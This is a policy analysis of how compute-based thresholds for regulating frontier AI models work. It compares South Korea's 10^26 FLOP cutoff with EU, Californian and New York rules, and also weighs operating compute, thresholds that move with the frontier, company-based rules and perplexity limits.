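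A regulator can learn little about a model from its compute per answer without also knowing how capable the model is. A model with 10^10 active parameters uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write a million tokens, as much as a model with 10^12 active parameters uses to write 10,000. The smaller model may have written its million tokens without making progress. A user could also easily avoid a limit on each answer by splitting a job into a hundred requests and combining the results.

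*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises a deeper objection. Training thresholds separate models that might be dangerous from models that probably aren't. If the threshold included operating compute, whether a model exceeded it would depend on how the model was being used. The same model might exceed the threshold when working on a mathematical proof but not when translating a menu, so its developer could not tell in advance which duties applied.

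Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra compute per request into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer lets it use 10^15, they would treat it as a model trained with 10^26. The increase from 10^11 to 10^15 is four factors of ten, though they describe it as three.

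The starting figure is a bigger problem because it is too low. A model with 10^11 parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, takes about 10^24 FLOP to train and 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a single token. The "normal" request in the example is therefore less than one token long, and 10^15 FLOP covers only 5,000 tokens. Under this rule, a model could reach the Korean cutoff by writing a long essay. A workable version would need a realistic baseline and a separate conversion rate for each type of task, and the rates would change whenever someone found a better way to use the extra compute.

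Ord also considers keeping the training compute threshold but adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. A developer could apply that rule before release, but it would cover far more models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and SK Telecom's A.X K2, for example, both took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer would also have to decide how much reasoning ability a model needs for the lower threshold to apply.

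### Total compute of a service

A model with 10^12 active parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP of operating compute after processing 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 50 days at a trillion tokens a day. Running a model takes a third as many operations per token as training it, so its operating compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

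The total compute used to run a model grows for as long as the service operates, so any service that lasts long enough will cross a fixed threshold. The law would have to set a period, such as 10^26 FLOP in a year. Even then, the threshold would mostly cover popular services. A homework helper with 10^10 active parameters would cross 10^26 FLOP in 50 days if it handled 100 trillion tokens a day. A criminal group that ran a billion tokens through a model with 10^12 active parameters would use only 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

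Regulators can still reasonably be concerned about how widely a model is used. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that a widely used model with a political or cultural bias can gradually shift what a whole society believes, even if the model isn't especially advanced. They consider such harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certain to be happening already.

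Röttger and colleagues would measure a model's use by counting people. Each month, companies that host the model would report how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests, and the regulator would add up the reports. Röttger and colleagues reject a simple count of requests because one user can make a great many. Operating compute has the same flaw, since one engineer running a team of agents overnight can use more of it than thousands of people asking for recipes. For the harms they describe, the number of people matters more than the amount of compute, so a user count is the better measure even of scale.

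### Speed of a data centre and the US reporting line

The nearest precedent for a rule on compute used to run models is a reporting duty in the 2023 US executive order, with a threshold based on computing speed. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The duty applied to clusters in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical top speed of at least about 10^20 operations per second.

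At full speed, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second could train a model to the Korean cutoff in under twelve days. It could instead run a model with 10^12 active parameters at 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 50 million tokens per second, enough for 5,000 answers of 10,000 tokens every second. If each answer took a thousand times as much computation, the cluster could give only five per second. The speed of a data centre therefore limits how widely its owner can offer an ability that depends on heavy computation, but no one can tell from the speed alone whether the owner has a dangerous model or uses the data centre for something else, such as weather forecasting.

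The US reporting line was better suited to finding training runs than to finding large services. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is less than a quarter of the line. If its chips reached only a third of their top speed, the service would need about 70,000 H100s, and their combined top speed would still be below the line. The company could also divide them among ten sites of 7,000 chips each, because chips working on separate answers don't need to exchange data. The order probably included its condition about fast networks because chips training a single model do need to exchange data.

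Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could copy the US reporting duty to identify companies that could train a large model without declaring it. Meta, for example, has announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, which would have a combined top speed of about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The US order lasted less than fifteen months, so the duty had little time to prove useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order showed that governments can administer this type of reporting, but adds that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the duty.

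### Records, privacy and private copies

The companies that host models already keep most of the records that a rule on operating compute would need. *Beyond Training* examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services and found that all four count the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning. They also separately count cached tokens, which the software has already processed and can reuse. Because reusing tokens takes less compute, a regulator that multiplied the total token count by 2 × 10^12 FLOP would overstate the compute used.

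To turn tokens into FLOP, the regulator also needs the number of active parameters, which the developers of closed models usually keep secret. A developer may know that number but not how much its model is used in total, because other companies can host it. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's Claude. South Korea would have to collect figures from every host, including foreign ones, and decide whether to count only requests from Korean users.

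Reporting a model's total usage raises fewer privacy problems than reporting individual answers. A host can report that a model processed 30 trillion tokens in a month without revealing anything about a particular person. A rule on compute per answer would require records of individual requests, and a rule on compute per job would also require linking requests from the same account. Anyone with those records could see that a law firm had started a huge research project, or that a journalist had spent all night analysing a set of documents. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't, and that the law in this area is underdeveloped.

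People who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no records with a host. Röttger and colleagues exclude this personal use because it would hardly change a count of millions of users. That is sensible for measuring scale, but a rule aimed at dangerous abilities can't ignore private use, since a single user may be enough to cause harm. For the attacker who makes thirty attempts with Kimi K3 on rented chips, the chip owner's bill would show only that a customer had used some computing time.

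Timing is the hardest obstacle because the amount of use, unlike training compute, becomes clear only after release. In the 50-day example, safety duties would begin seven weeks after the public got access, and by then people could have their own copies of an open-weight model. A company can forecast demand when it reserves chips, but a rule based on forecasts would favour companies that forecast low demand.

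### Operating compute as a test condition

The compute used to run a model is more useful for deciding how to test it than whether to test it. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the most reasoning a customer can request in one call, and test the model for dangerous abilities at that maximum. A model that seems harmless after 1,000 tokens of reasoning might succeed at an attack after 100,000. For open-weight models, the proposal requires only a statement in the model's documentation, because the developer can't control what users do with their copies.

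A maximum for each call would not account for agents that make hundreds of calls. If a provider allows 100,000 tokens per call and an agent makes 300 calls, the whole job can use 30 million tokens. A better test would set a budget for the whole job, based on how much compute a determined attacker could pay for. The developer of an open-weight model would have to choose that budget without a service limit as a guide.

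South Korea's ministry could set a minimum compute budget for the red-team tests in its guidelines without changing the 10^26 FLOP cutoff. It could also state that a large increase in the computation available for each job counts as a modification that increases the risk, which would require the developer to submit new results. These changes would improve the assessment of models above the cutoff, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would remain outside Article 32 no matter how much computation its users gave it.

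## Revising the threshold and combining it with other tests

The South Korean government can change its 10^26 FLOP cutoff by presidential decree in about two months. The National Assembly would have to amend the AI Basic Act to replace compute with another measure, or to cover dangerous models regardless of their compute. A government working group has spent most of 2026 reviewing the Act, but published accounts of its work don't mention the compute cutoff.

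### Who can change the figure

Article 32 of the Act applies to AI whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold that the government sets by presidential decree. The science ministry publishes a draft decree, takes comments and sends the text to the cabinet and the president. Shin & Kim date the draft of the 2026 amendments to 21 May, and 정 confirms that the amended decree took effect on 21 July.

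Amending the Act takes longer. According to Shin & Kim, the National Assembly passed the latest amendments on 30 December 2025. Some took effect on 22 January, but those that needed new provisions in the decree did not until July, almost seven months after the vote.

The AI Act itself sets the EU's 10^25 figure, but Article 51(3) lets the European Commission update it by a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. As Erben and colleagues point out, Article 51(3) also covers the benchmarks and indicators for judging a model's capabilities. So the Commission can develop other tests alongside the compute figure without new legislation.

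California's threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. This broadly follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted a way to update the threshold's value and, if necessary, replace the metric itself.

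| | Who changes the number | Procedure | Can the same procedure replace compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The president, on the ministry's draft | Decree after public comment, about two months in 2026 | No |
| EU | The European Commission | Delegated act, usually at least three months after adoption | Partly, by adding benchmarks and indicators |
| California | The state legislature | New law, informed by a yearly review | Yes |

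A quick procedure lets a government correct a bad cutoff before it misclassifies many models, but it makes planning harder for developers. Suppose a developer starts a 145-day training run on 1 March, expecting to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP. On 1 April the ministry proposes lowering the cutoff to 5 × 10^25, and the change takes effect on 1 June. When the run ends in late July, the developer may have safety duties that it did not have when it booked the chips. The ministry could avoid this by applying a lower cutoff only to runs that start after the change. A higher cutoff could take effect at once, since it only removes duties.

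### When to raise the figure and when to lower it

Erben and colleagues give three reasons to revise a compute threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. The other two are usually reasons to raise it. A regulator can assess only so many models, and society may learn to cope with an ability that was once dangerous, for example if defenders start using AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

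The right threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third. After two years, a cutoff that began at 10^26 FLOP would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep its position relative to the largest runs. To keep covering the same ability, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25. These figures differ by a factor of 225, so a ministry needs to decide what its threshold is for before it can revise it sensibly.

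Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year to check how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training methods have become. They admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before developers began training models to reason at length. With yearly reviews, regulators could miss a change of that size for months.

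Evidence on efficiency is the hardest to get. The best way to measure the value of a new training method is to train models with and without it, but this is extremely expensive at the scale of the largest models. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators set aside money for such experiments. South Korea could start more cheaply by comparing the test scores of new models with their declared compute.

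The ministry could review the figure twice a year but commit to changing it only if two reviews in a row found the number of covered models outside a published range, such as 10 to 20. Developers would then have at least six months' warning. The threshold would stay slightly out of date for longer, but that seems acceptable given that estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two or more.

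### What the Korean review has produced

The ministry began reviewing the Act weeks after it took effect. Lee (2026), in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, reported on 31 March that the review would give industry, academia and civil society a formal forum to discuss changes. The working group has about 50 members in three subgroups, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. In September a smaller drafting team began turning the group's discussions into legal text. The team was considering offering alternative versions of articles on which members strongly disagreed.

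BSA expected the group to reconsider the compute criterion, but the reported results concern other matters. On 9 December, *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* (박, 2026) described a draft that would clarify who counts as a developer, an operator using AI or an ordinary user. It would also keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and rely on existing law for AI agents. The group justified light regulation by saying that AI services had caused no particular problems so far and that global competition was fierce.

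Neither 이 nor 박 mentions the compute criterion. The group may have discussed it without reaching a conclusion, or left it to the ministry. A preference for minimal regulation makes a lower cutoff less likely, but is compatible with keeping 10^26 or raising it. 박 adds that the government still has to consider whether to extend the grace period on fines, which was not on the group's agenda.

The presidential AI council has also made a new law on frontier models less likely. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that on 6 November the council decided ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or the rules under them before proposing separate AI laws. Members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years. The council exempted defence and national security,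 which the Act doesn't cover, and still allows separate laws where speed matters for industry, such as on data centres.

The council wants the government to clarify existing standards for companies instead of adding duties. A notice explaining what "most advanced" means in Article 32, or which computation counts towards the total, would fit that approach. Lowering the cutoff would be harder to justify, because it would put duties on companies that now have none. But the council also called for rapid legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law can't handle. A serious attack using a model below the cutoff would probably meet that test.

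The review has made the rules less certain. BSA (2026) calls for delaying the Safety Notice because companies would otherwise have to prepare for duties that might soon change. But a delay would leave the incident-reporting deadlines without legal force. The ministry could adopt those deadlines now and leave the disputed definitions for later.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Adding a second test can make a compute rule narrower or wider. If the rule applies only to models that meet both tests, it will cover fewer harmless models but miss more of the dangerous ones. If meeting either test is enough, it will cover more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

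Suppose a regulator has three tests, each of which flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that covers only models flagged by all three tests would include 73 per cent of the dangerous models (0.9^3) and under 1 per cent of the harmless ones (0.2^3). A rule that covers models flagged by any of the tests would include 99.9 per cent of the dangerous models, but also 49 per cent of the harmless ones (1 − 0.8^3). Real tests overlap, because models with a lot of training compute also tend to be advanced, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

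South Korea's rule applies only to models that meet all of its compute, technology and risk conditions. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic-risk models too. In California, 10^26 operations are enough to trigger some duties, but the heavier ones apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The table applies these rules to six invented models.

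| Model | Developer's revenue | South Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose model, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | Safety duties | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties |
| The same model from a start-up | $50 million | Safety duties | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties |
| Old general-purpose model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, now far behind the best | $5 billion | Probably none | Systemic-risk duties unless the provider contests them successfully | Full duties |
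| Leading general-purpose model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, good at hacking | $5 billion | None | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| General-purpose model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, good at hacking | $50 million | None | Systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it | None |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | None | None | None |

All three laws leave out the weather model, but for different reasons. The EU and California regulate only general-purpose models at these thresholds, and a developer can usually tell whether its model is general-purpose. In South Korea, the developer has to conclude that a weather model poses no wide and serious risk. The Korean condition is harder to apply, but it could cover a dangerous specialised model above 10^26 FLOP that the other two laws would not.

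South Korea's conditions also spare the old model's developer needless work, if a model can stop counting as "most advanced". They can't bring either of the hacking models under the rules. The ministry could change this without amending the Act by setting the compute figure much lower, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, and relying on the technology and risk conditions to exclude ordinary models. Both hacking models would then be covered if the smaller one also counted as most advanced. But many more developers would have to interpret two vague conditions, with no procedure for getting a ruling. The ministry should define those conditions before it lowers the figure that far.

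### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

The EU's power to designate models covers dangerous models that took little compute to train. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include test results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its numbers of business and other users, as well as its size and compute. Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold doesn't need to be perfect because the Commission can also designate models this way.

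Designation gives developers less certainty than a numerical threshold does. A company training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can't know in advance whether the Commission will designate the model, and the decision may come only after release. For an open-weight model, that may be too late to prevent misuse. The Commission could reduce both problems by publishing the test scores at which it would normally open a case, so that developers could run the same tests before release.

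The right to contest the presumption corrects the opposite error, where the threshold covers a harmless model. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission decides. Providers of most harmless models just above the threshold will probably have to go through this process or accept the duties, which is more work than a Korean developer faces. But the regulator learns that the model exists and sees the argument for exempting it.

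On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine other members of the Korean National Assembly introduced a bill that would give the state a similar power to designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts it among nine bills introduced in about six weeks to amend the Act. The bill's sponsors argue that the current law has no adequate system for managing high-risk models and the cyberattacks they make possible.

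Article 32 has no alternative to its compute test, and the power would add one if it applied regardless of compute. The power would need published criteria and a way to appeal. Without these, a developer's duties could depend on an official's view of what threatens national security. The bill would also amend the existing Act, as the presidential council prefers, but the working group's call for minimal regulation makes the bill less likely to pass soon.

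### Revenue tests in California and New York

California's revenue condition spares small companies the heavier duties. This reduces needless costs, but a company's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. In the table, the start-up and the large company have the same model, and a criminal could do as much harm with the start-up's. The condition also takes effect late, because it is based on revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not have the full duties until 2028, when its model might already have millions of users.

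The test does score well on certainty, because a regulator can check a company's revenue more easily than its training compute.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar rule, takes effect at the start of 2027. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state by 1 January (김, 2026, *중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화*). They must also publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with a maximum of about $20,300 in South Korea.

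The RAISE Act bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a threshold of 10^26 operations together with more than $100 million in computing costs. The state later amended it, and 김 gives the revenue figure but no compute figure. Older summaries may describe the wrong test, so anyone who needs to know whether the law covers a particular model should check the amended statute.

Registration would be useful in South Korea too. Even if developers do not have to report each model above 10^26 FLOP, a register of large developers would give the ministry a list of companies to ask.

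### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

A law could define its threshold as a share of the largest training run so far, for example one tenth. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a likely range of 6 to 35, while a fixed threshold covers a growing number each year.

The steady count comes partly from their assumption that about 90 per cent of training compute will keep going to models in that range. If total training compute and the largest model's compute both grow fivefold, the number of models in the range doesn't change. The count depends instead on the largest model's share of the total, which was 37 per cent in 2023. Assuming the average model in the range uses a fifth as much compute as the largest, the count would rise from about 12 to about 22 (0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2)) if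 that share fell to 20 per cent because more companies were training at that scale.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps old models from accumulating above it, so it mainly reduces needless assessments. It still misses dangerous models trained with little compute, and may miss more of them as the largest runs grow. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of one tenth would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 would still fall below that if its developer trained it on about as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

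Tying the threshold to the largest known training run creates a lot of uncertainty, because one company's run changes the duties of all the others. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest known run rose from 5 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would have risen ninefold in a day, from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, would no longer have been covered, although nothing about it had changed. Neither the regulator nor a developer in the middle of a training run could have predicted this.

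Undisclosed training runs make the problem worse. If a company had secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the correct threshold today would be 2 × 10^26, four times the figure based on Grok 4. Even a published estimate can be wrong by a factor of three, and the threshold would then be wrong by the same factor. A large company could also raise the threshold for everyone, including itself, by training one very large model badly.

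Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend in frontier models' training compute, which no single run could shift much. But the trend can break, as it seems to have done after Grok-3. Extrapolating fivefold annual growth from Grok-3 would have put the threshold at about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. Only two known models, Grok-3 and Grok 4, would have exceeded it, and by then Grok-3 was well behind the best models.

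In the most practical version, the regulator would calculate the threshold from the largest declared runs, publish it and keep it fixed for six months or a year, so developers would know the figure before they started training. In South Korea, this could also clarify the technology condition. The ministry could treat a model as using the most advanced technology if its training compute were within a factor of ten of the largest run, or if it scored close to the best models on published tests.

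### Rules that attach to companies

Rules for individual models work badly when a company spreads its compute across many models. Suppose a company trains five models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each and uses another 1.5 × 10^26 on experiments and synthetic data. It has used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but none of its models reaches the Korean cutoff. One of the five might still be the most capable model in the world. GPT-5 was probably in roughly this position.

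A rule could instead apply once a company's total compute for AI development in a year passed a set amount. The company would then have to assess all its important models, however much compute each one used. This would reduce the risk of missing a dangerous model from a large developer, including one it uses only internally. It would also avoid many arguments about whether compute spent on failed experiments or synthetic data counts towards a particular model, since all of it would count towards the company's total.

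Company-based rules miss a small company with an efficient training method, just as revenue tests miss DeepSeek. They can also cover a great deal of harmless work, such as a large developer's spelling checker, unless the law limits the duties to models with advanced abilities. The law would then still need a way to choose those models. A sensible law would use a company's size to decide who must keep records and report to the regulator, and then tests to decide which models need a full assessment.

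California already mixes the two approaches. Its law covers developers that train a model above the compute threshold, but a large developer's safety framework describes how the company manages risk more generally. Australia has announced plans for a law covering frontier AI companies that want to do business there, with independent assessments, incident reports and a new regulator. 김 notes that the Australian government has not yet set the timetable or the criteria for which companies the law will cover.

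How certain a company can be about whether a rule covers it depends on what the rule counts. Revenue is easy to determine but only loosely connected to AI. Total compute is more relevant, and large developers track it because they pay for it. But they would need to know whether to include compute used to answer customers' requests, research by a subsidiary abroad, and work on rented computers. A company could also divide its research between separate firms, so the law would have to add up the compute of firms under common control.

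### Limits based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested using a measure proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

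A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower perplexity is better. To calculate perplexity, software multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, takes the inverse of the product, and then takes the nth root. If a model gave the two right tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the product is 0.0625, its inverse is 16, and the square root of 16 gives a perplexity of 4.

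Scaling laws predict loss from training compute, and loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a developer can forecast perplexity before training. In the earlier power-law example, the loss of 2.12 at 10^26 FLOP corresponds to a perplexity of about 8.3.

One advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that the regulator would not have to revise it every time training became more efficient. If better methods let a developer reach a perplexity of 8.3 with only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would fall below the Korean cutoff, but a perplexity limit of 8.3 would still cover it. A perplexity limit would therefore miss fewer capable models trained with little compute.

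Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The objection about capability is convincing, because a model that practises a million programming problems may become much better at programming without predicting ordinary text any better. A company close to a perplexity limit would have a good reason to put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning. The model's perplexity would look stable while its ability to write code or attack a network continued to grow.

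Gaming is a more serious problem for a limit than for an ordinary benchmark, because a company would want its model to score badly. It could leave certain kinds of text out of the training data, or adjust the finished model so that it predicted the test text poorly but kept its other skills. Keeping the test text secret would help. Testing an earlier saved copy of the model would also help, but a regulator would need access to the developer's systems.

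Even honest companies could report perplexity figures that can't be compared if their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the phrase "heavy rain" a probability of 1 in 10,000. The first splits it into two tokens, so its perplexity is 100, the square root of 10,000. The second splits it into four, so its perplexity is 10, the fourth root. The models are equally good at predicting the phrase, but the second appears ten times better. A rule would have to measure prediction per character or byte and specify the text, the language and the amount of context each model gets.

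The proposal's measure would also have heavier consequences than Article 32's. A Korean developer above 10^26 FLOP can continue training and release its model while it carries out its safety duties. Under Altman and Brockman's plan, a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the limit. An error would either hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, so the measure would need to be much more reliable than one that only starts an assessment.

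South Korea would have to amend the Act to use perplexity as the trigger, but the ministry could ask developers to report it alongside their training compute. If a model predicted text far better than expected for its declared compute, the developer must have either used a better training method or understated the compute. The ministry would want to know about either when it next reviewed the threshold.
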